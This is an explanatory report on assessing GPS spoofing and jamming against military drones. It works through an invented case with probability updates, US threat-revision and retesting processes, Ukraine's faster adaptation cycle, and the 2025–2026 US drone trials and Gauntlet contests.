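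In the invented case, the army has used the command logs to rule out operator error and intrusion into the control link. Based on past losses, it initially puts the chance of a fault at 60 percent, jamming at 30 percent and spoofing at 10 percent. It then compares the drone's pictures with a map and finds that the reported position moved steadily away from the true one, while the telemetry showed healthy satellite signals.

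| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of this record | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 60% | 0.02 | 0.012 | 14% |
| Jamming | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 17% |
| Spoofing | 10% | 0.6 | 0.060 | 69% |

The products add up to 0.087, so the probability of spoofing is 0.060 divided by 0.087, or 69 percent. Spoofing is now the most likely explanation, although it began as the least likely, because it produces this record 30 times as often as a fault does and 12 times as often as jamming. The probability that spoofing produces this record is set at 0.6 because spoofing can also leave a different trace, such as a sudden jump.

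All the inputs are judgments, so the army should check how far the answer moves when they change:

| Change to the inputs | Chance of spoofing |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Spoofing starts at 2%, with fault still twice as likely as jamming | 29% |
| Spoofing starts at 30%, with the same ratio | 90% |
| Faults produce this record 10% of the time | 44% |
| Spoofing produces this record 30% of the time | 53% |
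| An unknown cause starts at 10%, scales down the others and produces this record 10% of the time | 61% |

The army should work hardest on estimating the chance that a fault would cause a steady drift with healthy signals, because it can measure that chance. Suppose 2 of the 100 known faults in its maintenance records did so. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent. The chance of spoofing would be 79 percent at the lower rate and 51 percent at the higher one. Engineers could narrow that range by introducing faults into spare drones and recording the results.

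New evidence can strengthen the answer or reverse it. Suppose a second drone, 3 kilometres away, drifted in the same way that afternoon. If the chance of this second drift is 1 percent under a fault, 10 percent under jamming and 50 percent under spoofing, the probability of spoofing rises to 95 percent. But two drones with the same software can share a bug. If the army therefore raises the chance under a fault to 30 percent, the probability of spoofing is 85 percent.

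Suppose instead that soldiers find the first drone's wreck and a bench test shows that its inertial sensor drifts. If half of drones lost to faults would show this defect, but only 1 percent of drones lost to other causes would, the probability that spoofing caused the loss falls to 9 percent.

Investigators can also mislead themselves by counting the same evidence twice. If they set the starting probability at 10 percent partly because they had heard about the drift, they shouldn't use the drift again to raise it to 69 percent. Writing down the starting figures before the team opens the signal record would prevent this.

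### From a cause to an attribution

The 69 percent applies only to the finding that the drone accepted a false signal, which could have come from the opponent, a friendly unit protecting its own position, or a badly installed re-radiator. In New Mexico, by contrast, everyone knew who had transmitted, but the cause of the crash was still undetermined.

A finding can't be more probable than another finding it depends on. If the army puts the chance of spoofing at 69 percent, and the chance that the opponent sent the signal, assuming there was spoofing, at 90 percent, then the chance that the opponent spoofed the drone is 0.69 × 0.9, or 62 percent. If the opponent did spoof it, there may be an 80 percent chance that the opponent tracked the drone and caused the drift on purpose, rather than by accident with a signal meant for something else. The chance that the incident demonstrates this skill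 is then about 50 percent. An official who turned "spoofing was likely" into "the opponent can track and mislead our drones" would be treating a conclusion with about even odds as likely.

| Finding | Probability | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The drone accepted a false satellite signal | 69% | The flight recorder, or logs from other receivers nearby |
| The opponent sent it | 62% | The transmitter's location |
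| The opponent can track a drone and start a gradual drift | 50% | The same pattern on several drones, or a captured transmitter |

Investigators may learn little about the opponent's equipment even from a confirmed attack, because a 1-watt transmitter 5 kilometres away and a 100-watt transmitter 50 kilometres away produce the same signal strength at the drone. If two monitoring stations had measured the signal's direction, investigators could locate the transmitter where the two bearings cross and use its distance from the drone to calculate its power. One successful attack also doesn't show how often the opponent succeeds, since it may have tried 50 times.

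The certainty required depends on the decision. A prosecutor has to prove a particular person's responsibility, and a government that publicly accuses another state needs evidence strong enough to stand up to a denial. Under American intelligence standards, an analyst could call the false signal and the opponent's role "likely", but should give the tracking skill a roughly even chance. Confidence in all three conclusions would be low because the flight recorder is missing and the starting probabilities are based on judgment.

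## Changing the assumption and retesting systems in service

After its investigation, the army in the invented case estimates a 69 percent chance that its missing drone accepted a false satellite signal, and about a 50 percent chance that the opponent can deliberately start a gradual drift. Version 1 of the threat assumption allows only a sudden jump, and the army owns 500 drones that passed tests against it. The army now has to decide what to change before it knows for certain what happened.

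### How an incident becomes a new requirement

In the United States, the formal process starts when a foreign capability breaches a critical intelligence parameter, the stated level at which that capability could compromise a system's mission. The steps below combine the Department of Defense's 2020 policy on acquisition intelligence, its 2021 guidebook and the Department of the Air Force's 2025 instruction. Other services may divide the work differently.

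| Step | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The command that uses the system | No fixed deadline |
| Intelligence assessment | The service's intelligence center | Continuous monitoring if resources allow, plus periodic reviews |
| Breach of a parameter | The intelligence center | A warning beforehand, where possible |
| Notice to the program office | The intelligence center | No fixed deadline |
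| Choice of response | A Configuration Steering Board, which the program manager convenes | Once a year, or out of cycle |
| Revised VOLT report | An intelligence center writes it; the Defense Intelligence Agency validates it for the largest programs | No fixed interval |
| Changed requirement | The service that sponsors the requirement | No fixed deadline |
| New test | The operational test agency, under a plan that the Pentagon's test director approves for listed programs | When the program's own criteria call for it |
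| Contract change | The program office, in negotiation with the manufacturer | Depends on the contract |

The invented incident might not start this process. Suppose the program office had followed the best practice described earlier and written its parameter as a signal strength at the drone. A gradual drift needs more skill than a jump but no more power, so the opponent could have used it without exceeding the parameter. The program's analyst would then have to propose a new parameter for the opponent's skill. The Air Force instruction allows this, since analysts are expected to review parameters and add new ones throughout a system's life. It also lets a command request changes to a system in service because of an emerging threat, even if no one has declared a breach.

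Analysts also have to decide how sure they must be before declaring a breach. The 2021 guidebook defines a breach as an adversary's capability exceeding the parameter, but the definition doesn't include a probability. At even odds, one intelligence center might declare a breach while another waited for a second incident. Under the Air Force's system, a center can instead forecast a breach, which lets the program start work without anyone having to claim that the opponent already has the capability. Acting on a forecast also fits the 2020 policy, which is meant to get programs to plan and pay for upgrades before a breach happens.

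After a breach, the program manager must convene the Configuration Steering Board, which reviews changes to requirements and technical changes large enough to affect a program's cost or schedule. In the Air Force, the board meets once a year, and the program's intelligence analyst can work with the manager to arrange an extra meeting. If nobody requests an extra meeting, an incident that happens a month after the annual one could wait eleven months for review. The manager has some reason to delay because he or she is responsible for the program's budget.

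The 2020 policy provided a check from outside the program by requiring the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, to review breaches and recommend responses to the services. But the policy tied that review to the joint requirements system that the Pentagon replaced in January 2026, so it's unclear how much of the review survives.

The board can do more than order a repair. According to the 2021 guidebook, intelligence on a parameter may lead to a revised requirement, a gradual upgrade or an entirely new program. For the invented drone, these might be a requirement that coordinates stay accurate during a drift, a software update for the existing 500 drones, or a successor that doesn't rely on satellite navigation.

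The public record doesn't show how long a revision takes. The guidebook encourages program offices to review open parameters "periodically" but doesn't say how often. Intelligence staff track the parameters in COLISEUM, the system through which programs request intelligence, and keep the sample parameters on a classified network. An outsider can't compare the date of an incident with the date of the revised report.

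Suppose the incident report takes 1 week, the assessment 4 weeks, the revised VOLT report 12, the retest 8 and the contract change 16. If the board meets once a year, the average wait for a meeting is 26 weeks and the whole process takes 67. The army could save 24 weeks by calling the board within 2 weeks, and another 8 by running the retest while analysts revise the report. It would then have its test results after 15 weeks and finish after 35.

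Retesting early means testing against an assumption that nobody has validated yet. That seems a reasonable risk here, since at worst the army spends a few weeks flying against a drift that the opponent turns out not to use. The army should be more careful about rewriting the contract on the same evidence, because a contract change is much harder to undo.

### How far to generalise from one incident

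The missing drone's error of 1.2 kilometres matches a drift of 2 metres per second over ten minutes. The narrowest revision would be to add only this attack to the assumption, and the broadest would be to assume that the opponent can deceive any sensor, but neither would help the army much.

A better scope for the revised assumption is everything the opponent could easily change. If its transmitter can shift a drone's calculated position east at 2 metres per second, its operators can probably shift it north at 1 metre per second by changing a setting. They could also start the drift at a different point in the flight, or jam the receiver first. A laser attack on the drone's camera falls outside this scope because it would take different equipment and the incident provides no evidence of it.

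The army should also check which of its other machines share the weakness. If a robotic truck uses the same navigation filter, it has the same weakness even though nobody has attacked one. The 2021 guidebook encourages analysts to circulate the threat assessments they write for a single program, because other programs may face similar threats. To identify the affected systems, the army would need a list of the receiver and filter each one uses, and it should draw up that list before an incident.

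One incident is weak evidence of how often the attack works. Suppose the 500 drones have made 400 flights in total, with one known case of drift. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 1.4 percent of flights, and that range holds only if soldiers noticed every case. They found this one only because they later came across the vehicles. If a drone returned with false coordinates for vehicles nobody visited, its flight would be counted as a success.

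The most common way to generalise too little is to prepare only for the last attack. If the army retests the drone only by replaying the signal from the incident, a repaired drone may pass and still accept a signal that drifts slightly more slowly. The Air Force instruction calls in general terms for programs to move from reactive adjustments to changes made ahead of the threat. This is hard to do because the army has a recording of only the last attack. A practical compromise is to vary that recording in the ways that would be easy for the opponent.

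The opposite mistake is to wait for certainty. The army may never recover the drone's missing flight recorder, so an official who wants proof before changing anything may end up waiting until the opponent attacks again. Waiting can also look responsible, because nobody has to defend a costly decision that later proves unnecessary.

### Version 2 of the assumption

The army rewrites the invented entry as version 2. These fields change:

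| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The public GPS signal format; nothing about the drone's software | Possibly the receiver and software as well, from the missing drone |
| Access | The drone's receiver, by radio; no captured drone | The receiver, by radio; possibly one captured drone |
| Skill | A sudden jump to a false position; no gradual drift | A smooth drift below 3 metres per second, in any direction, starting from the drone's true position; jumps remain possible |
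| Date | In use now; no change expected before 2038 | Plausibly in use now; review in three months and after any similar incident |
| Source | One captured transmitter and one exercise | The same, plus telemetry and pictures from one incident |
| Confidence | Power: moderate. Distance: low | The same for power and distance. Skill: low, at about even odds |

The opponent may now be examining the drone that didn't come back, so the knowledge and access fields need updating. They are easy to forget because the investigation concentrated on the false signal. The power and distance fields stay the same because the incident gives no reason to change them.

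The limit of 3 metres per second comes from the drone's simplified navigation filter, described earlier, which accepts only slower drifts. The opponent may well be able to produce a drift of 5 metres per second, but this drone would reject it. The army should record that reasoning next to the number, because the limit would be wrong if a later release of the software accepted faster drifts or if another program used the entry for a different drone.

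The army can check version 2 by calculation before it books a test range. The earlier pass mark requires the drone to report the positions of at least nine of twelve vehicles to within 100 metres and to mark any less accurate coordinates as unreliable. Suppose the drone reports one vehicle every 50 seconds for ten minutes and has no other errors. At a drift of r metres per second, its position is wrong by about r × (t − 4) metres after t seconds, because the filter's estimate trails the false position by four seconds of drift.

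| False signal | Reports within 100 m | Worse reports marked unreliable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 2 km (version 1) | 12 of 12 | None to mark | Pass |
| Drift of 0.2 m/s | 10 of 12 | 0 of 2 | Fail |
| Drift of 0.5 m/s | 4 of 12 | 0 of 8 | Fail |
| Drift of 1 m/s | 2 of 12 | 0 of 10 | Fail |
| Drift of 2 m/s | 1 of 12 | 0 of 11 | Fail |
| Drift of 2.9 m/s | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Fail |

The drone that passed version 1 fails version 2 at every speed in the table. The filter never rejects a position, so the software raises no alarm and marks none of the wrong reports as unreliable. When the error grows at 0.2 metres per second, the drone reports enough vehicles accurately and fails only on the missing warnings. Below about 0.17 metres per second it would pass, because the error wouldn't reach 100 metres within ten minutes.

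Real flights are still necessary because the drone's actual filter is more complicated than the simplified one, and the antenna may weaken the false signal enough to keep it out of the receiver. But the army needs very few flights to confirm a failure. If the drone succeeded on 90 percent of flights, the chance of it failing three independent flights in a row would be one in a thousand.

To show that a repair works, the army would again need 29 flights without a failure, and those flights should cover the whole range of drift speeds. It should also repeat the tests for version 1, because changing the filter to stop a drift could weaken its protection against a jump.

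### Retest now, refit later

Suppose the threat in version 2, if real, would cost the army $20 million in lost equipment and failed missions unless it acts. A retest costs $4 million. Refitting all 500 drones with better antennas costs $15 million, which is less than the $20 million refit considered earlier because it wouldn't have to cope with a closer transmitter as well. If an action would prevent the whole loss, it is worth its price when the chance of the threat exceeds the cost divided by the loss:

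| Action | Cost | Calculation | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | $4 million | 4 ÷ 20 | 20% |
| Refit | $15 million | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |

At 69 percent, the expected loss is $13.8 million. That is well above the price of the retest but slightly below the price of the refit, so the army should retest now and gather more evidence before it refits.

The 69 percent figure covers false signals from any source, so the army should use it if a friendly transmitter could accidentally do the same damage as the opponent. If only deliberate attacks would cause the loss, the army should use the 50 percent chance that the opponent has the skill. The decision is the same because both figures lie between the two thresholds.

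The 20 percent threshold is too generous to the retest, however. A test doesn't protect a drone, and it can prevent the loss only if it leads to a remedy that costs little. If the chance of finding one is q, the threshold rises to 20 percent divided by q:

| Chance that the retest finds a cheap remedy | Retest worth doing above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 29% | 69% |
| 25% | 80% |

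The army should therefore ask its engineers what they expect to learn. One possible cheap remedy is a software update that makes the drone compare its position with a landmark every 35 seconds. Even a drift of 3 metres per second would put the drone only 93 metres off in that time. After the landmark corrected the drone's position, the next false position would differ from it by far more than the filter's 15-metre limit, so the filter would reject it and could raise an alarm. A slower drift might pass the first check or two, but the gap would keep growing until the filter rejected the false position.

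The remedy depends on the camera seeing landmarks, which it can't always do. If the engineers thought the remedy had an even chance of working where the army flies, the retest would be worth its cost at either 69 or 50 percent. If they had no remedy to try, the retest could only confirm the weakness, and the army would do better to spend the money on intelligence.

More evidence could settle the question of the refit. The investigation showed how the probability would move:

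- If soldiers recover the wreck and find a drifting inertial sensor, the chance of spoofing falls to 9 percent. Neither a retest nor a refit is then worth its cost on the evidence of this incident.
- If a second drone drifted in the same way, the chance rises to 95 percent, and the army should refit unless the retest has found something cheaper.
- If the two drones may share a software bug, the chance is 85 percent. The refit is still worthwhile, though the army should look for the bug first.

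Waiting for this evidence can also be costly. Suppose the $20 million loss would build up evenly over two years. During three months of waiting, the army risks an eighth of it, or $2.5 million, and at a probability of 69 percent the expected cost is about $1.7 million. The refit can then prevent only the remaining $17.5 million, so the probability needed to justify it rises from 75 to 86 percent. If the new evidence put the probability at 85 percent, the refit would fall just short of being justified, although the same probability would have justified it three months earlier.

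The same calculation would eventually rule out any refit. That is sensible for a drone near the end of its life, but it doesn't justify delaying the decision when the drone is new. Setting a decision date in advance would help. The army could decide when the retest results arrive, using whatever evidence it has by then.

### What to do with the drones already in service

Soldiers will keep flying the 500 drones while the army investigates, tests and negotiates. The easiest protection is to limit how soldiers use the drones. Within a day, the army could tell them not to fire at coordinates from this drone without a second source, such as an observer or another type of drone. They would miss some targets, because a vehicle may move before anyone confirms its position. Grounding the fleet would eliminate the false coordinates but leave the soldiers without reconnaissance.

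The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 makes program managers plan for such moments before delivery. They must write down which events after fielding will trigger new tests. Their test plans must list the measures of performance that testers will have to evaluate again as the threat changes or as the system gains new sensors and data. They must also include a plan for monitoring both the design and the environment. The manual leaves the triggers themselves to each program. The invented army might choose these:

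| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Analysts change a field in the threat assumption | Retest every scenario linked to that field |
| The developer releases new software | Run the automated cable tests; fly again if the navigation filter has changed |
| Soldiers take the drone to a new region | Test the vehicle recogniser on pictures from that region |
| Reported coordinates are more than 100 m off on two flights in a month | Investigate within a week |
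| Twelve months pass without any other trigger | Run the current test suite on five drones taken from units |

The last row covers changes that no single event reveals, such as wear in the inertial sensors of older drones. It is important to test drones already in use by units because a new one from the factory may perform better.

For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 goes further. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook quotes its rules on changes after the first operational test. Testers must check that any change hasn't weakened critical safety features, and the test director can order extra tests for each new operating state. A change to the rules by which the machine moves from one state to another may require a new operational test of the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing, including tests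 of whether it can still resist interference by outsiders. (The update ordered in June 2026 may change these rules.)

The invented drone carries no weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, but the guidebook recommends the same principles for all autonomous systems, and they would apply to the landmark check. A drone that detects that its satellite receiver is unreliable and switches to its camera enters a new operating state. The army would need to test how well the drone flies in that state and whether it enters and leaves the state at the right times. If it switched back to satellite navigation too early, it would accept the false signal again.

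Monitoring can find an attack that no soldier notices. The guidebook suggests combining data logs, telemetry and user feedback, and having a dedicated team attack systems already in service. If the hypothetical drones send back the short summaries suggested earlier, the army can compare drones with one another. When six drones in the same valley show the same steady mismatch on the same afternoon, interference is a much better explanation than a faulty sensor. The guidebook also warns that this work requires staff and equipment for as long as the system is in use, causes some disruption to operations, and creates a risk that collected data will leak. An opponent who obtained that data would learn which of its attacks had worked.

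Under the manual, test organisations should also support ways of returning a system to earlier software or a safer mode when it performs badly. Earlier software is the right remedy when an update caused the problem. If release 4 of the vehicle recogniser starts reporting tractors as tanks, soldiers can go back to release 3 the same day. Earlier software wouldn't help against the drift, because every release of the invented drone uses the same filter. The army would need a safer mode instead, perhaps one that reports vehicles without coordinates. Old software can also bring back old faults, and it may never have been tested against the present threat, so testers should keep running the last good release against the current test suite.

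Commanders may decide that they need the drones without any new limits. A waiver can be the right choice, for example when soldiers are under attack and would otherwise have no reconnaissance. It should state which threat the drones haven't passed a test against, who accepted the risk, where the waiver applies and when it ends. Ending it after 90 days would force somebody to review the evidence again. Without an end date, a temporary risk can become normal practice unnoticed.

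Under the Air Force instruction, units can ask their chain of command to waive the duty to monitor intelligence parameters and issue breach notices. A program that hasn't received a breach notice should therefore check that somebody is still monitoring those parameters.

### Ukraine's faster cycle

Ukraine has had to revise its assumptions about Russian jamming much faster than any annual board could. In written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine stayed at peak effectiveness for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. His main example was Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. It hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent of the time six weeks later.

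A Washington Post report supports the size of that fall but not its speed. *Russian jamming leaves some high-tech U.S. weapons ineffective in Ukraine* (Khurshudyan and Horton, 2024), which drew on confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that Excalibur's success rate dropped below 10 percent over months and that Ukraine then stopped using the shell. At either speed, the invented army would have struggled to keep up on its accelerated schedule, which produces test results after 15 weeks and a contract change after 35.

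Ukrainian units can move faster partly because they skip most of the steps in the American process. Drone crews report a failure directly to a workshop or manufacturer, which changes a radio frequency, an antenna or some software and sends the result back to the front without waiting for anyone to validate a threat report. The drones are also cheap and short-lived. *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 study by Watling and Reynolds for the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, an improvement reaches the front with the next delivery, and there is little point in refitting old drones. An army with 500 drones that cost $100,000 each can't replace its fleet every few weeks.

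This speed makes it harder for Ukraine to tell why a drone failed. In a later RUSI study, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the crew. Jamming, pilot error, bad weather and faulty parts can all bring down a drone. If a workshop changes the antenna and the next ten drones do better, it may not know whether the new antenna helped or the Russian jammer moved.

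Small samples can also lead soldiers to give up on a weapon too early. Tucker (2024), in Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says*, reported remarks by William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition. LaPlante described a ground-launched version of an air-launched weapon that the United States sent to Ukraine after safety tests and minimal operational testing. It didn't work, partly because of electromagnetic interference. He said soldiers fighting for their lives will try such a weapon three times and then throw it aside.

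Three attempts are a reasonable way to reject a weapon that almost never works. A weapon that hits 6 percent of the time misses all three in 83 percent of cases. But a weapon that hits half the time, which could be very useful, also misses all three in one case out of eight. The example is also a reason not to skip the operational test, since a few launches under modern jamming might have revealed the problem before the weapon reached soldiers who had no time to diagnose it.

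Sometimes it is better to remove the weakness than to revise the assumption again. Starting in 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian units flew attack drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so a jammer has no radio link to disrupt, and crews no longer have to guess which frequencies the other side will jam next. However, the spool adds weight, and the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The opponent has to physically attack the drone, the cable or the crew, so an adversary model for such a drone would need to include all three kinds of attack.

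A fiber-optic cable would protect the hypothetical drone's control link but not its satellite receiver, where the false signal enters, so the drone would still send back the wrong coordinates. Most fiber-optic attack drones avoid this problem because a pilot steers them by video and doesn't need satellite positions. A reconnaissance drone that has to report coordinates can't give up satellite positioning as easily.

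The invented army could still move faster, as Ukraine does, by installing the landmark check on 20 drones after a week of cable tests and a few flights. It would give them to units that agree to report every error. The other 480 drones would keep their old software and the rule about a second source while testers flew the full 29 flights against version 2. If the update caused crashes or false alarms, the army would need to restore only 20 drones. It would also know within weeks whether the opponent had already found a way around the landmark check.

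## How US drone contests raised their jamming conditions, 2025 to 2026

Ukrainian units learn at the front whether a drone can withstand jamming, but the American military has to arrange the jamming itself. Conditions in its public drone trials changed a great deal over fifteen months. A trial in Alaska in June 2025 used old Army jammers. A much larger contest in Georgia in February 2026 had no deliberate jamming, and a contest in Colorado that summer reintroduced it with modern Ukrainian equipment.

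The trials mostly involved one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets. Many of the entrants have limited autonomy. A pilot steers remotely using the drone's video, and software takes over only for the final approach, if at all. The results are therefore better evidence about radio links and pilots than about machines that choose their own actions.

### Alaska, June 2025

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) held the Alaska trial over four days on a range near Fort Wainwright. Some flights were for Artemis, a DIU project to find cheap long-range attack drones that could work despite jamming and spoofing. Albon (2025) reports in *Jammed and confused* that four companies had Artemis contracts but only AV (formerly AeroVironment) and Dragoon flew in Alaska. Two Ukrainian firms were testing in Ukraine, where a Russian attack had destroyed one firm's factory.

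Soldiers from the Army's 11th Airborne Division did the jamming, but their equipment was poorly suited to disrupting the drones' control links. They had more success on the second day, when the tests shifted towards jamming satellite navigation, according to Defense News.

That day AV's Red Dragon drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Dragoon's Sender flew past its target, came down and caught fire. Both drones were getting closer to their targets by the end of the trial, but neither performed well under jamming.

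Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial for DIU, said it was too early to diagnose the failures because jamming and software bugs can interact. His caution seems justified, especially for Red Dragon. Its navigation doesn't depend on satellites, so satellite jamming alone would be an unlikely cause of its failure. A disrupted control link or a software fault would explain it better, but engineers would need the flight logs to know. The companies were also fixing their drones while the soldiers were learning to use their jammers better, so comparing the first and last days wouldn't show how much either side had improved.

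Success in Alaska would not have guaranteed a sale. DIU had spent months asking the military services to take over Artemis, but had found none willing. A company that met its contract terms could get only a "success memo", which would let a willing buyer move quickly to a production contract.

### From Gauntlet I to Gauntlet II

The Drone Dominance Program, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, links tests directly to purchases. It has a budget of $1.1 billion for four rounds, each with a test event called a Gauntlet. In *Drone Dominance Program Phase I* (2025), the notice that opened the first round, the Department of Defense promised to publish quantities and prices in advance and to buy what companies demonstrated in live competition. DIU runs the program with the Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office that conducts the Gauntlets. The Gauntlets are contests for prototype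 orders, separate from the formal operational tests that each service's test agency conducts.

Gauntlet I began at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 17 February 2026, with 26 companies. Military operators trained for two hours on each drone before flying it. They attacked a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, then searched for targets in an urban area. The organisers explicitly left out resistance to counter-drone measures, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. (FPV, or first-person view, means the pilot steers by the drone's camera.) One returning competitor called Gauntlet I "a very basic straightforward engagement" in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*.

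*Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, by Zoldi, reports that Travis Metz, who leads the program, said Georgia's pine canopy had put an unplanned strain on the drones' radio links. Drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable did well there. The winner, the Shrike from the British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner SkyFall, trailed a cable about 20 kilometres long.

The rules for Gauntlet II, in the Drone Dominance Program's *Request for Solutions*, changed much more than the jamming:

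| Condition | Gauntlet I, February–March 2026 | Gauntlet II, late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Written applications | Written applications, a flying qualifier and on-time delivery of 120 drones |
| Missions | The same drones attempted a strike at up to 10 km and an urban attack | Companies could enter different drones for strikes at 5–20 km and for attacks within 2 km, including inside buildings |
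| Targets | Stationary | Stationary and moving |
| Interference | No deliberate counter-drone measures | Jamming, with control links and satellite navigation degraded or denied |
| Training | Two hours | Three or four days |
| Scoring | Mission results, operators' ratings and production capacity | The same categories, with stricter rules on the origin of parts |
| Orders | About 30,000 drones from 11 companies | About 60,000 drones from 9 companies |

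Sources differ on the length of training. The official request planned about three days, but at an industry briefing Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt of the Test Resource Management Center said four days, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Sources also differ on whether Gauntlet I included night flights. Metz said the urban missions did, while Inside Unmanned Systems reported that night operations were not part of the test.

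Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* described the planned interference as continuous. The official request doesn't specify the interference's power, distance or frequency, and it warns companies that they won't know the full scenarios beforehand. That makes it harder for a company to tune its drone to the test, but a unit that receives the drones also can't tell from the public rules how strong a jammer they withstood.

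### How scores turned into orders

Each Gauntlet II mission had five winners, with planned orders falling from 8,000 drones for first place to 4,000 for fifth. The California company Neros came first in close-quarters attack and third in long-range strike, which entitled it to orders for 8,000 and 6,000 drones. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) confirms that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, which came first in long-range strike. At the official prices of $4,500 per long-range drone and $3,500 per close-quarters drone, the planned 60,000 drones would cost $240 million before munitions.

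A high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a drone resists jamming well. The Gauntlet II request calls performance under radio and satellite interference "paramount", but production capacity and operators' ratings also count toward rank, and the program doesn't publish its scoring method. In Gauntlet I, General Cherry, Firestorm, Draganfly and three other companies did well in the missions but did not make the combined leaderboard. The program described that leaderboard as a "snapshot" of performance in particular missions, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*.

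Operators' ratings have the same limitation. Operators answered questions after each mission in Gauntlet I, and Metz said that the answers to one of them, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measure. An operator who had never flown the drone under jamming could honestly answer yes even if jamming would make it fail.

The Pentagon therefore ordered 30,000 drones after Gauntlet I without first testing them against deliberate jamming in the contest. That decision is easier to defend if units use the drones for training. Metz wanted large numbers of cheap drones to push the services into changing their tactics and training, and soldiers can start learning with a drone that has a weak radio link. But a unit that takes the same drone into combat needs to know that the contest did not test it against deliberate jamming.

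Deliveries add a further delay. By mid-June the military had accepted a first batch, and companies had shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reported that parts were scarce. The winners of Gauntlet II have five months to complete their orders. Burkardt said battlefield feedback changes what drones need about every 45 days, so the requirements could change three times before the last drones arrive.

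### Why more drones flew farther

In Gauntlet II, at Fort Carson, Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms from 19 companies, compared with roughly 800 in Georgia. All 11 platforms in the long-distance tests reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres in Gauntlet I, according to DIU figures quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The results improved despite increased jamming, but almost everything else changed too, so they don't show how well the drones resist jamming.

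The two figures may measure different things. The 11 platforms are designs, and a design might count as reaching 15 kilometres after one successful flight. The 24 percent could refer to individual drones. Suppose every flight had a 24 percent chance of success and each of the 11 designs made 20 independent attempts. The chance that every design would succeed at least once is (1 − 0.76²⁰)¹¹, or about 96 percent, without any improvement in the drones. With 10 attempts each, it is 48 percent. If the 24 percent refers to designs instead, only about six of the 26 reached 10 kilometres in Gauntlet I, and the improvement is much more impressive.

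The qualifier also removed weak designs before Gauntlet II began. In June, 49 companies brought 79 systems to Camp Grayling, Michigan, where company pilots flew them. The rules called for dismissing any long-range drone that couldn't fly 10 kilometres. sUAS News' *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage* (2026) reported that 19 companies advanced. Gauntlet I had no such flying test beforehand, so its 24 percent includes drones that the qualifier would probably have eliminated.

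The finalists had other advantages. Companies could enter a larger drone for distance and a smaller one for flying through windows, instead of one drone that had to do both. The program encouraged them to improve their drones between the qualifier and the Gauntlet. Operators with several days of training were less likely to lose a drone through their own mistakes.

An invented trial shows how these changes could hide the effect of jamming:

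| Training | Jamming | Flights that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | Off | 24% |
| Four days | Off | 95% |
| Four days | On | 70% |

The jamming stopped many flights and cut the success rate by 25 percentage points. The top and bottom rows alone don't show this drop. They show a gain of 46 points under harder conditions, and they would show the same gain if the middle figure had been 71 percent and the jamming had cut the rate by only one point. The public results of the two Gauntlets have no equivalent of the middle row.

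Skycutter's results also suggest that more than the jamming changed. A fiber-optic drone should have gained an advantage when the jamming began, but Skycutter fell from first place overall to fourth in long-range strike and missed the top five in close quarters. Its rivals may have improved, or Skycutter may have entered a different drone. A new rule in Gauntlet II also required every system to have a wireless control link, even if it had a cable.

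Testers could isolate a drone's resistance to jamming by flying it on the same route with the same crews and switching the jammers on and off in random order. The qualifier's rules required a similar comparison, in which testers would fly fiber-optic drones both with and without the cable. Results for each design could show how much a drone's success depended on its cable, but the public leaderboard ranks companies by overall score.

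Testers would also need data from the drone to explain a failure. The request describes live telemetry as preferred but not mandatory. Without it, a tester who watches a drone crash under jamming may be as uncertain about the cause as Emeneker was in Alaska.

### A Ukrainian company as the opponent

Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, was originally supposed to act as the opposing team in Gauntlet II. In October 2026, *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the Ukrainian company Phantom Defense had built the counter-drone environment. It isn't clear how the company and the task force divided the work.

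According to *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Systems from Phantom Defense Tested in USA* (Safronov, 2026), Phantom Defense brought several models of its Specter jammer and a system called Streamhunter that intercepts drones' video signals. A command system detected the drones, coordinated the jammers and checked whether the jamming had worked. Ukrainian forces already use the equipment, so it was far more current than the Army's jammers in Alaska.

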